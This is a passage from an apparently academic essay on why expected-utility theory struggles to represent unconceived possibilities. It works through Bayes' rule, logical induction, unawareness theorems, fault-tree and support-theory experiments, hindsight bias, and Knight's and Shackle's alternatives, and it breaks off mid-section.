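Expected-utility theory can represent an improbable outcome, because that outcome is on the list of possible outcomes. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that mains hum will spoil an experiment worth 100, and a filter that would prevent this costs 0.5. Without the filter, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is more than the filter costs, so the engineer should buy it even though it probably won't be needed.

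The theory also includes a rule for learning from evidence, *Bayes' rule*:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here *P*(*H*) is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence *E*, and *P*(*E* | *H*) is the *likelihood*, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. *P*(*E*) is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of prior times likelihood. Suppose the engineer sees a 50 Hz signal, which has a probability of 0.9 if there is hum and 0.01 if there is not. The signal surprises the engineer, who can still update the probability of hum from 1% to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%.

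### Uncomputed consequences and logical omniscience

Savage's theory assumes logical omniscience. He wrote in a footnote that a person whose behaviour is logical cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that has a method of solution. Such a person would already know the ten-thousandth digit of π.

The assumption comes from the rules of probability. If *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true as a matter of logic, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A person who obeys the rules must therefore be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, they must be equally sure that it is false. Either way, they cannot give the claim a probability of 10%, as a sensible person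 who has not done the calculation would.

Likewise, a designer who obeys these rules and knows a program and its input cannot be unsure of its output. The theory leaves out Turing's point that people do not grasp all the consequences of a fact at once, so it cannot represent anyone being surprised by a consequence they had not computed.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed loosening the rules of probability to fit what a person knows. Someone would have to give a logical truth a probability of 1 only if they knew it was a logical truth, and to make *B* at least as probable as *A* only if they knew that *A* implies *B*.

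Hacking's idea also weakens the traditional argument that anyone who breaks the stricter rules will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Suppose the digit is 7, and someone sells a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The seller is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else. But the seller could not have known this without doing the calculation, so the loss does not show that the seller was irrational.

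Hacking's approach permits uncertainty about mathematics but does not determine how confident a person should be before they have a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with an imaginary stock market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The price of the share is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with limited risk and an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

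For example, suppose a reasoner keeps pricing the claim "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as *n* increases. A trader could sell one share for each digit. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader will pay out an average of 10 cents a share and keep the other 20. A logical inductor must therefore move its price towards 10 cents, as long as nobody has an efficient way to predict the digits.

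Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that satisfies this criterion, though they consider it impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it does not direct its computation toward particular questions. Still, it shows that a precise theory of probability can allow for uncomputed consequences.

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence in its language, but the language is fixed from the start. If a designer's language could describe transistors and voltages but not radio waves, the designer could not assign a probability to the circuit being a radio, however much they calculated.

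### When every hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of zero

Failing to think of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero. Dekel and colleagues point out that the uninformative remark "event *x* might or might not happen" can change the decision of someone who had not thought of *x*. If a colleague had told Bird and Layzell that their circuit might or might not pick up radio, they might have shielded the board. The same remark would have made no difference to someone who had already ruled out radio.

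In both cases, though, Bayes' rule can break down. Imagine a designer who allows for only three explanations of a circuit's behaviour, and then sees a signal that disappears whenever someone switches off a computer across the room. The designer had believed that this could not happen under any of them:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the evidence | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit is a genuine oscillator | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
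| The circuit is amplifying mains hum | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| The circuit produces no signal | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to zero, so *P*(*E*) = 0. The new probability that the circuit is a genuine oscillator is

$$P(\text{oscillator} \mid E) = \frac{0 \times 0.60}{0} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no defined value. The designer has just watched something happen, and the rule gives no answer about what to believe next.

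One common safeguard is *Cromwell's law*, the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Suppose the designer follows it and gives the evidence a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 if the circuit is an oscillator and 1 in 100,000 under each of the other hypotheses. The probability of an oscillator is then 0.00006 / 0.000064, or about 94%. Bayes' rule now gives an answer, but it makes the designer much more confident in a false explanation, because the true one is not on the list.

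The argument that expected-utility theory cannot represent this kind of surprise runs as follows:

1. The theory evaluates an act by the probabilities and utilities of its outcomes in the states that the decision-maker distinguishes.
2. An unconceived possibility is not one of those states, or any combination of them.
3. So the decision-maker has no probability for it, and no utility for what it would lead to.
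4. Bayes' rule only moves probability among possibilities that are already on the list.
5. So the theory can represent neither what the decision-maker expected of such a possibility nor how their beliefs should change when it happens.

Svetlova and van Elst (2014) argue in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that probabilities express ignorance of *which* event on a list will occur, whereas surprise requires an incomplete list. This is too strong for surprise in general, since improbable outcomes surprise people too, but it is right about unconceived possibilities.

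### Adding "something else happens"

The main reply is that a designer can complete the list of outcomes by adding a catch-all, such as "something else happens". The theory can use this entry only if the entry has a probability, a likelihood for any evidence that might arrive, and a utility under each act.

The probability is the easiest part to supply. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) assesses a physics theory in which known particles have heavier partners. The model includes explicit probabilities for "unconceived alternatives" that could explain the facts that favour the theory. Its imagined physicists differ only in how probable they think other explanations are, including unconceived ones.

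Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, makes the strongest case for such probabilities. Schipper agrees that nobody can have beliefs about a particular thing they have never conceived of. But someone who makes repeated observations can have a probability that the next one will be of a new kind, and one formula for it is

$$P(\text{next is new}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

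where *T* is the number of observations so far and *k* the number of different kinds among them. The constant θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start, and α how much past novelty leads them to expect more. Suppose a team has logged 20 faults of 6 different kinds. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the probability that the next fault will be of a new kind is 4/21, or 19%. With α = 0 and θ = 1, which gives a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838, it is 1/21, or about 5%. Schipper shows how to work out both constants from a person's choices among bets, so the method stays within expected-utility theory.

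A designer can therefore assign a probability to being surprised without assigning one to any particular surprise. But Schipper's approach assumes that the order of the observations does not matter, which makes sense if the process that produces them stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for faults in an unchanging product, but much less so for a new AI model with abilities that no earlier model had. People also tend to give catch-all outcomes too little probability.

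The likelihood is harder. The probability of the evidence given "something else" is an average over every hypothesis that the phrase covers, and the designer cannot list them. Suppose the designer of the mysterious circuit had given "something else" a prior of 5% and reduced the other three in proportion. If those three give the evidence a likelihood of exactly zero, the catch-all ends up with a probability of 1, whatever its own likelihood, as long as that is above zero. The designer at least learns that the list was missing something. But if the designer follows Cromwell's law and uses the small likelihoods from before, the result depends on a number that nobody has a good way to choose:

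| Likelihood of the evidence given "something else" | Probability of "something else" after the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% |

The physicists have an easier task than a designer deciding what to test, because the alternatives they have not conceived are explanations of facts they already know, and the designer does not yet have the facts.

The utility is even harder to assign. Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 if it behaves in one of the expected ways, holding it back is worth 0, and "something else" has a probability of 5%. If *u* is the utility of releasing the system when something else happens, the expected utility of release is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05*u*. Release is therefore the better choice only if *u* is greater than −190. But "something else" covers both welcome discoveries like AlphaGo's Move 37 and disasters like the deaths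 that followed the hospital's new ordering system, so the designer cannot tell whether *u* is above or below −190.

A catch-all also does little to help choose between specific precautions. A filter stops hum and a shield stops radio interference, but how well either works against "something else" depends on what that something is. A catch-all can at most support general precautions, such as keeping money in reserve or making the system easy to switch off.

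*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has a more ambitious solution, which is to start with a class that already contains every reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis *H* gets a prior of 2<sup>−*K*(*H*)</sup>, where *K*(*H*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe gets a prior of about one in a million. If somebody proposes a new hypothesis, they give it the prior it would have had from the beginning and then update on all the evidence so far. This choice of prior also discourages people from tailoring hypotheses to fit the data, since a tailored hypothesis usually needs a longer program.

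But no general method can calculate *K*(*H*), and no designer could go through the whole class anyway. The proposal describes an ideal reasoner who, unlike Bird and Layzell, already has every hypothesis.

The decision theorist Peter Fishburn suggested another way to guarantee a complete list of states, which Dekel and colleagues discuss. If a person is choosing among three acts, every possible combination of three payoffs, one for each act, counts as a state. Whatever happens, the acts will have some payoffs, so nothing falls outside the list. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every function from states to consequences, so a person choosing among three acts would also have to rank infinitely many artificial ones that nobody could ever offer them.

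### A theorem about unawareness

These replies are about which numbers to put in the table. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether a list of states, even without probabilities, can describe a person as unaware of anything.

One of their examples comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who was planning to build a house and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. He did not know that they would forbid it, and he did not know that he did not know. Someone who is merely uncertain about the regulations is aware of not knowing what they say.

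Dekel and colleagues then tried to represent unawareness with a story about Dr Watson, adapted from an earlier one by the economist John Geanakoplos:

| State | What happens in the night | States Watson considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: a human intruder | the dog barks | *a* |
| *b*: a dog intrudes | the cat howls | *b* |
| *c*: no intruder | nothing | *a*, *b*, *c* |

In state *c*, Sherlock Holmes infers from the silence that nobody came. Watson overlooks the silence and rules nothing out.

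Watson *knows* an event if it includes every state he considers possible. Let *K*(*E*) be the set of states in which he knows *E*, and *U*(*E*) the set in which he is unaware of it. The symbol ¬ means "all the states not in", Ω is the set of all states, and ∅ is the empty set.

Watson knows that there is a human intruder only in state *a*. In *b* he knows that he does not know this, because he has ruled out *a*. In *c* he does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know. This pattern continues however many more times one adds "he does not know that", so in *c* he seems unaware of the human intruder.

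Watson is unaware of the human intruder only in state *c*, so his unawareness of the intruder is the event {*c*}. There is no state in which he knows {*c*}, so in every state he knows that he does not know it, which means he is never unaware of {*c*}. In state *c* he is therefore aware of his own unawareness of the human intruder, even though he supposedly does not have the intruder in mind.

To exclude such cases, Dekel and colleagues proposed three axioms, which hold for every event *E*:

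- *Plausibility*: *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). Someone who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they do not know it.
- *KU introspection*: *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅. Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event.
- *AU introspection*: *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)). Someone who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Watson violates AU introspection. The theorem shows that no other example would do better if the person also knows all tautologies, such as "either there is an intruder or there is not". A tautology is true in every state, so this assumption, *necessitation*, says that *K*(Ω) = Ω. The proof takes three lines:

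$$\begin{aligned}
U(E) &\subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K \neg K(U(E)) && \text{(AU introspection, then plausibility)}\\
&= \neg K(\Omega) && \text{(KU introspection: } K(U(E)) = \varnothing \text{, so } \neg K(U(E)) = \Omega)\\
&= \varnothing && \text{(necessitation)}
\end{aligned}$$

So *U*(*E*) is empty for every event *E*, and the person is never unaware of anything. Someone unaware of radio would have to not know the statement "I do not know that I am unaware of radio." But that statement is true in every state of the model, and the person knows every statement that is true in every state.

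Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, avoids the last line by redefining knowledge so that an unaware person does not know tautologies. This removes the contradiction but has a serious drawback, because in state *c* Watson would then know nothing, not even that there either is or is not an intruder.

Dekel and colleagues had already shown that dropping necessitation would not be enough. They replaced it with a weaker assumption, that anyone who is aware of something knows the obvious tautologies about it, such as "if it is true, it is true". Under that assumption, a person who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They attribute this to using the same states as both the modeller's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own. If the person is unaware of radio, their own descriptions should not mention it. Many later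 models therefore give the person a separate, less detailed list of states.

### An objection to the theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the proof but deny that it rules out unawareness. They distinguish *real* states, which represent situations the modeller wants to describe, from *subjective* states, which help to specify what the person knows. A state can be both. To model rational people who doubt one another's rationality, an economist must include states in which those people are irrational, even though the economist is not predicting that they ever will be.

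The three axioms are reasonable for real states, but the proof needs them to hold in every state. Fritz and Lederman find no argument for this, and they note that Dekel and colleagues' own alternative lets the ordinary laws of logic fail in subjective states. They also argue that KU introspection must fail in some subjective states. By AU introspection and plausibility, an unaware person does not know that they do not know they are unaware. Models usually represent someone's not knowing a claim by including, among the states that person considers possible, one in which the claim is false. Here, that is a state in which the person does know they are unaware, which violates KU introspection, so the second line of the proof fails.

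Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model to show that this works. In its one real state, the person satisfies all three axioms and knows every tautology, but is still unaware of an event.

The subjective states in such a model are peculiar, because a person who has never thought of radio would consider possible a state in which they know they are unaware of radio. Fritz and Lederman answer that a subjective state is a device for specifying what the person knows and is aware of in the real states, and need not represent anything in the person's mind. That seems a fair defence of the model as an outsider's description.

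Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result, which applies even to a single real state. If anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of both *p* and *q*, then a person who is aware of anything is aware of everything. Both assumptions are widely accepted, but Fritz and Lederman reject the second. In a state-space model, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" is the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", because neither is true in any state. A person can conceive of that event by thinking about sheep, without having the concept of a black hole.

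Whether this is convincing depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. They defend state-space models only for attention and conception. Failing to process a sentence is closer to failing to compute a consequence. Bird and Layzell presumably had the concept of radio, so they lacked awareness in the sense of attention.

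The claim that standard state-space models preclude unawareness is therefore too strong. A modeller who knows about the radio can put it on the full list and represent Bird and Layzell as choosing from a less detailed one. But this does not refute the argument that expected-utility theory leaves out unconceived possibilities, because it concerns the list the designers themselves had when they chose, and they could not have put the radio on that list without first thinking of it.

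Fritz and Lederman's version of decision theory also starts with a probability for every event on the full list, but the person uses only the probabilities of events they are attending to. This is believable for inattention, since an engineer who was not thinking about radio might well have offered a probability if asked. It is much less believable for someone who lacks the concept. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor fifty years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, and it is hard to see how that doctor could already have had a probability for it.

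## What behavioural decision theory explains about surprise

*Behavioural decision theory* studies how people actually judge and choose, and how they depart from the ideal chooser that Savage's theory describes. An early review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), dealt mainly with how people judge probabilities and how they choose. The field should help explain why technologies surprise their designers, though there is a serious argument that it does not apply to possibilities that nobody conceived.

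Behavioural decision theory covers surprise at outcomes that people had judged improbable. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a game for people who had just answered trivia questions and stated the odds that each answer was right. Players paid a dollar for each wrong answer to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or higher. The rules called these wrong answers "your surprises". For every answer given such odds, right or wrong, the experimenter also drew a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, and paid the player a dollar if it was red. The game favoured anyone whose odds were accurate. Most people were eager to play, and they lost so much that the researchers returned the money. In a related experiment on causes of death, people were right on only 73% of the answers to which they gave odds of 100 to 1, compared with the 99% that accurate odds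 would have produced.

Engineers can be overconfident in the same way. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven eminent geotechnical engineers to predict the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the seven ranges included it.

### Prospect theory and the missing term

The field's best-known theory of choice is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. For a simple gamble that yields outcome *x<sub>i</sub>* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, its formula is

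$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\,v(x_i)$$

Two things differ from expected utility. The function *v* measures gains and losses from a reference point, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The function *w* turns each probability into a *decision weight*, which reflects how much influence the outcome has on the choice. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed this form for it:

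$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.65, a probability of 1% gets a weight of about 6.7%, while 50% gets about 45% and 99% about 95%. So an engineer who faces a 1% chance that mains hum will ruin an experiment worth 100 may act as if the chance were nearly 7%. If *v* is proportional to the loss, the engineer would pay up to 6.7 for a filter whose expected benefit is 1.

This helps explain why people overinsure against some unlikely outcomes, but each term in the sum needs an outcome and a probability. The designers had neither for the evolved radio before it happened, so the sum has no term for it, and no choice of *w* or *v* can add one. Kahneman and Tversky also included a stage called *editing*, in which people simplify a gamble before they evaluate it. People can round numbers off or discard very unlikely outcomes at this stage, but they start from outcomes they are already considering.

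### Unknown probabilities, known states

Research on *ambiguity* seems closer to the problem because it concerns people who do not know the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the opposite. These people seem to dislike bets whose odds they do not know, which is called *ambiguity aversion*.

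Economists have built several theories that allow for people's preference for known odds over unknown ones. In one, by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each act by the least favourable one. If an untested coin might land heads anywhere from 45% to 55% of the time, this person values a bet that pays $100 on heads at $45, but values the same bet on a coin known to be fair at $50.

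But the person in Ellsberg's example knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow, and the example does not cover the possibility of a green one. Svetlova and van Elst observe that theories of this kind, including prospect theory's weights, replace the single probability but keep a finite and exhaustive list of states. They find the same restriction in the modern version of a theory by the economist George Shackle, who measured an event's "degree of potential surprise" instead of its probability. The modern version assigns degrees of surprise only to states on the list.

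Researchers usually define a bias as a departure from the orthodox norm, which also supports the claim that unconceived possibilities fall outside the field. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 that they are right, but is right 73% of the time, has departed from the norm by 26 percentage points. But the norm gives no correct probability for an event that is not on a designer's list, so a designer who assigns it no probability does not seem to have departed from the norm.

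### The car that would not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied what people do with an incomplete list. Engineers use fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail, to assess things like nuclear reactors. The tree in this study showed why a car might fail to start. Students estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused, including a last branch for "all other problems".

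Some students saw the full tree, while others saw one of two trees from which the researchers had removed three branches. The instructions warned everybody that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. A student who noticed what was missing should have moved its share into "all other problems". These are the average estimates, in per cent:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
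|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "other" should have been* | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

People assigned most of the removed branches' share to the branches that remained. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This result is arguably more worrying for designers, because leaving causes of failure off a diagram can make the whole system look safer.

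The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Those who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to "other". With the first pruned tree this rose to 21.5%, when it should have risen to 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. The difference appears larger than they judged, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other" and the students with the same tree moved only 16%. But there were just 29 mechanics, so the difference is uncertain.

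This experiment answers the argument about norms by showing that the orthodox theory applies to a catch-all even though it does not say how large the catch-all should be. The theory requires a set of causes to receive the same total whether the diagram lists them separately or lumps them together. The students gave different totals, so we can tell they were wrong without knowing the true rate of ignition trouble.

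### Why unnamed possibilities lose weight

The leading explanation of such results is *support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a *support*, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is *A*'s share of the total:

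$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

People usually give a description more support when it names the particular cases it covers, because the names remind them of some cases and draw their attention to others. A phrase like "none of the above" names no cases, so people give it too little support.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) report the effect in doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" totalled 69%, though together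 they covered the same cases as "none of the above" on the short list. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

The formula can turn this into a measure of neglect. Let the percentages on the long list stand for support, so that the two diagnoses on both lists have 31 units and everything else has 69. If the two keep their 31 units on the short list, "none of the above" must have had *s* units, where

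$$\frac{s}{s + 31} = 0.50, \qquad \text{so } s = 31$$

Packing the other diagnoses into one phrase reduced their support from 69 to 31, or 45% of its original value. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call this fraction a *global weight*. The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the mechanics and 0.19 for the students, whichever pruned tree they saw. The model is only approximate. In the medical case, it predicts that gastroenteritis would rise to 26% on the short list, but it rose to 31%.

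Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people simply overrate whatever a researcher asks them about. They asked some medical students for the chance that a heart patient would survive a stay in hospital, and others for the chance that the patient would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. But when four groups of expert physicians each judged one of four possible lifespans for the same patient, the averages added up to 164%. The excess appeared only when the outcome being judged had several alternatives that the question did not list separately. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that estimates for just two alternatives can also add up to more or less than 100%, and they proposed an extension of support theory.

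Neglecting unnamed possibilities also affects what people do. When a description of a feverish patient mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% of medical students recommended a brain scan. When it named four more serious possibilities as well, 32% did.

People seem to neglect alternatives more as their favoured explanation gets stronger. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier model in which the global weight falls linearly as support for the main hypothesis rises. People go through the alternatives one by one when they are unsure about that hypothesis, but mostly ask whether it might be wrong when they find it convincing. If designers behave like this, they will think least about alternatives when a system appears to be working as they intended.

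### When naming a possibility makes it seem less likely

Support theory predicts that spelling out a description never reduces its judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, found that it can. They asked 162 students in Britain and the United States questions such as how likely it is that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. When the questions were worded this generally, the average answer was 56.2%. Adding a typical example, as in "tarantulas or some other types of pets", hardly changed the average (57.3%), but adding an untypical one, as in "horses or some other types of pets", reduced it to 44.6%.

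Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people interpret a category through its typical members, so an odd example makes the whole category seem less likely. The fault-tree result still holds, since batteries and ignition systems are typical reasons for a car not to start. But a team that adds "or the circuit turns into a radio" to a list of possible faults could then judge faults in general less likely than before.

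### Hindsight and the memory of being surprised

Much of the evidence for designer surprise is testimony, and hindsight research bears on how far to trust it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) had people in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Others did the same after reading a final sentence, usually false, that presented one of the four as what really happened.

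Readers who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the estimate rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among readers told that the Gurkhas had won. Across four events and six versions of the experiment, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed which facts seemed important. Readers told of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers having learned caution after "sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those told of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, the metal tracks on the circuit board look like an obvious clue once somebody knows about the evolved radio.

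In further experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated both what they would have known without being told and what others had actually known. An onlooker who says that the designers should have seen it coming is therefore a poor judge of what they could have foreseen. This bias also tends to make designers forget their own surprise, so their reports of astonishment are more credible than they would be if memory only exaggerated surprise. However, Mazursky and Ofir found that memory does sometimes exaggerate it.

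Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated one of them with 890 people and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The research-training group FORRT, which keeps a record of replications of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, also lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*. Both of those studies added questions about symptoms of depression. The effect is probably real, given the size of the successful replication, but it may not appear in every setting.

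Hindsight bias may also be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier finding that people's memories of their own estimates shifted even when they learned only the true values for *other* objects of the same kind, and that their estimates for new objects also improved. On this view, a designer who learns most from a surprise might later find it hardest to remember being surprised. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of the opposite case, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn and a "surprise-free past" leads to a future full of surprises.

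Fischhoff's questionnaire listed all four outcomes for every reader, so readers did not have to think of any themselves. The experiments show that people misjudge how probable an outcome had seemed, but not whether they misremember having thought of it at all. The second question is the relevant one when a designer says that nobody had thought of something.

### Where the search stops

A different tradition in the field starts with how people find their options. In the 1950s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people have to discover their options and the consequences with limited time and limited ability to calculate, rather than starting with a complete set of both. He called this *bounded rationality*. In his simplest model, a person decides what would be good enough, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. The standard rises if good options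 are easy to find and falls if they are not.

On this account, we should expect people to overlook some possibilities. An engineer might work through possible sources of interference, deal with mains hum, and stop because the circuit's signal now looks clean enough on the bench. The search ends before the engineer considers radio, so the engineer never judges how likely it is. This is only a guess at what happened in Bird and Layzell's laboratory, since nobody recorded how they chose their precautions, but it fits a scoring rule that excluded hum and nothing else. Similarly, Go players' old rule about the third and fourth lines let them skip many bad moves, but it also led them to overlook the good one AlphaGo played.

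An orthodox theorist can reply that searching is another act with costs and benefits. If one more week of looking for faults costs 5 and has a 10% chance of finding one that would have cost 80, the expected benefit is 8 and the search should continue. But the 10% and the 80 describe faults that nobody has thought of yet, so they are as hard to justify as the numbers for "something else happens". Simon's model does not require them, because it only describes when people stop searching, whether or not that is the best time to stop.

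### Correcting for what is missing

The claim that designer surprise falls outside behavioural decision theory is therefore too strong. It holds for prospect theory and the theories of ambiguity, but not for the research on fault trees, support and bounded rationality, which concerns the lists of possibilities that are taken as given in the other theories. But the researchers already knew the causes that people neglected in those experiments. Most of the students had surely heard of ignition trouble too, but they failed to think of it, which is different from lacking the idea.

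This limits how far a designer can use the results. Suppose a team gives "all other problems" 14% and wants to correct for neglect. If the team discounts unnamed causes as heavily as the students did, with a weight of 0.19, the corrected figure is about 46%. If it discounts them like the Stanford doctors, with a weight of 0.45, the figure is about 27%. And if its list is nearly complete, 14% may already be too high. The researchers could calculate a weight only because another group had seen the full list, and no such group exists for a new technology.

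A corrected figure also doesn't identify the missing cause. Slovic and colleagues come closest to doing so, with a list of ways experts overlook routes to disaster. One is failing to see how a system works as a whole. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Another is failing to anticipate that a single event can disable several supposedly independent safeguards. One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. An engineer with this list would know to check where the cables run. The entry about systems as a whole also covers the evolved radio, but it is too general for anyone to have learned from it that the circuit board needed shielding.

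## Decision theories designed for unforeseen possibilities

A designer may know that a list of possible failures is incomplete without knowing what is missing, and still have to decide whether to release the product. Since the 1940s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed different theories for making such decisions.

A railway company has written a program that decides which repairs its crews do first. The program's designer can release it at every depot, try it at one depot, or hold it back, and has thought of three ways it could turn out:

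| | Works as intended (0.6) | Works slowly (0.3) | Misses urgent repairs (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release everywhere** | 10 | 2 | −20 |
| **Trial at one depot** | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| **Hold back** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs include everything the designer expects to follow from each choice. The expected utilities are 4.6, 2.4 and 0, so under expected-utility theory the designer should choose a full release. But the designer has not thought about the depot staff, who will notice that urgent repairs get done first and start labelling routine repairs as urgent. Truly urgent repairs will then have to wait. This would reduce the payoff by 30 after a full release and by 4 after a trial.

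### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people can determine the probabilities objectively, as in a casino, from *uncertainty*, where they cannot measure them accurately. The railway designer faces uncertainty, because nobody has released this program before and the three probabilities are educated guesses.

Suppose the designer admits this and says only that the chance of missing urgent repairs is between 0.1 and 0.4, with "works as intended" always twice as likely as "works slowly". At 0.4, the expected utility is −3.6 for a full release and 0.6 for a trial. A designer who judges each option by the probabilities least favourable to it, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of ambiguity, will therefore choose the trial.

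This caution happens to protect the company from the mislabelling, even though the designer still has not thought of it. Knight's distinction, like Ellsberg's urn, concerns only the probabilities of possibilities that people have already listed.

### Shackle's potential surprise

George Shackle thought probability was the wrong measure for decisions like this, and from 1949 he developed a replacement called *potential surprise*, which is how surprised a person expects to be if an outcome happens. It ranges from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to 1, for one that seems impossible. These values are degrees of disbelief and, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to 1. The railway designer might give 0 to both "works as intended" and "works slowly", and 0.4 to "misses urgent repairs".

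Shackle thought that people judge each option by just two outcomes, the gain and the loss that most grip their attention. An outcome grips more if it is large and less if it would be surprising. He left the exact relationship open, but a simple version for an outcome of size *x* with potential surprise *y* is

$$\text{grip} = |x|\,(1 - y)$$

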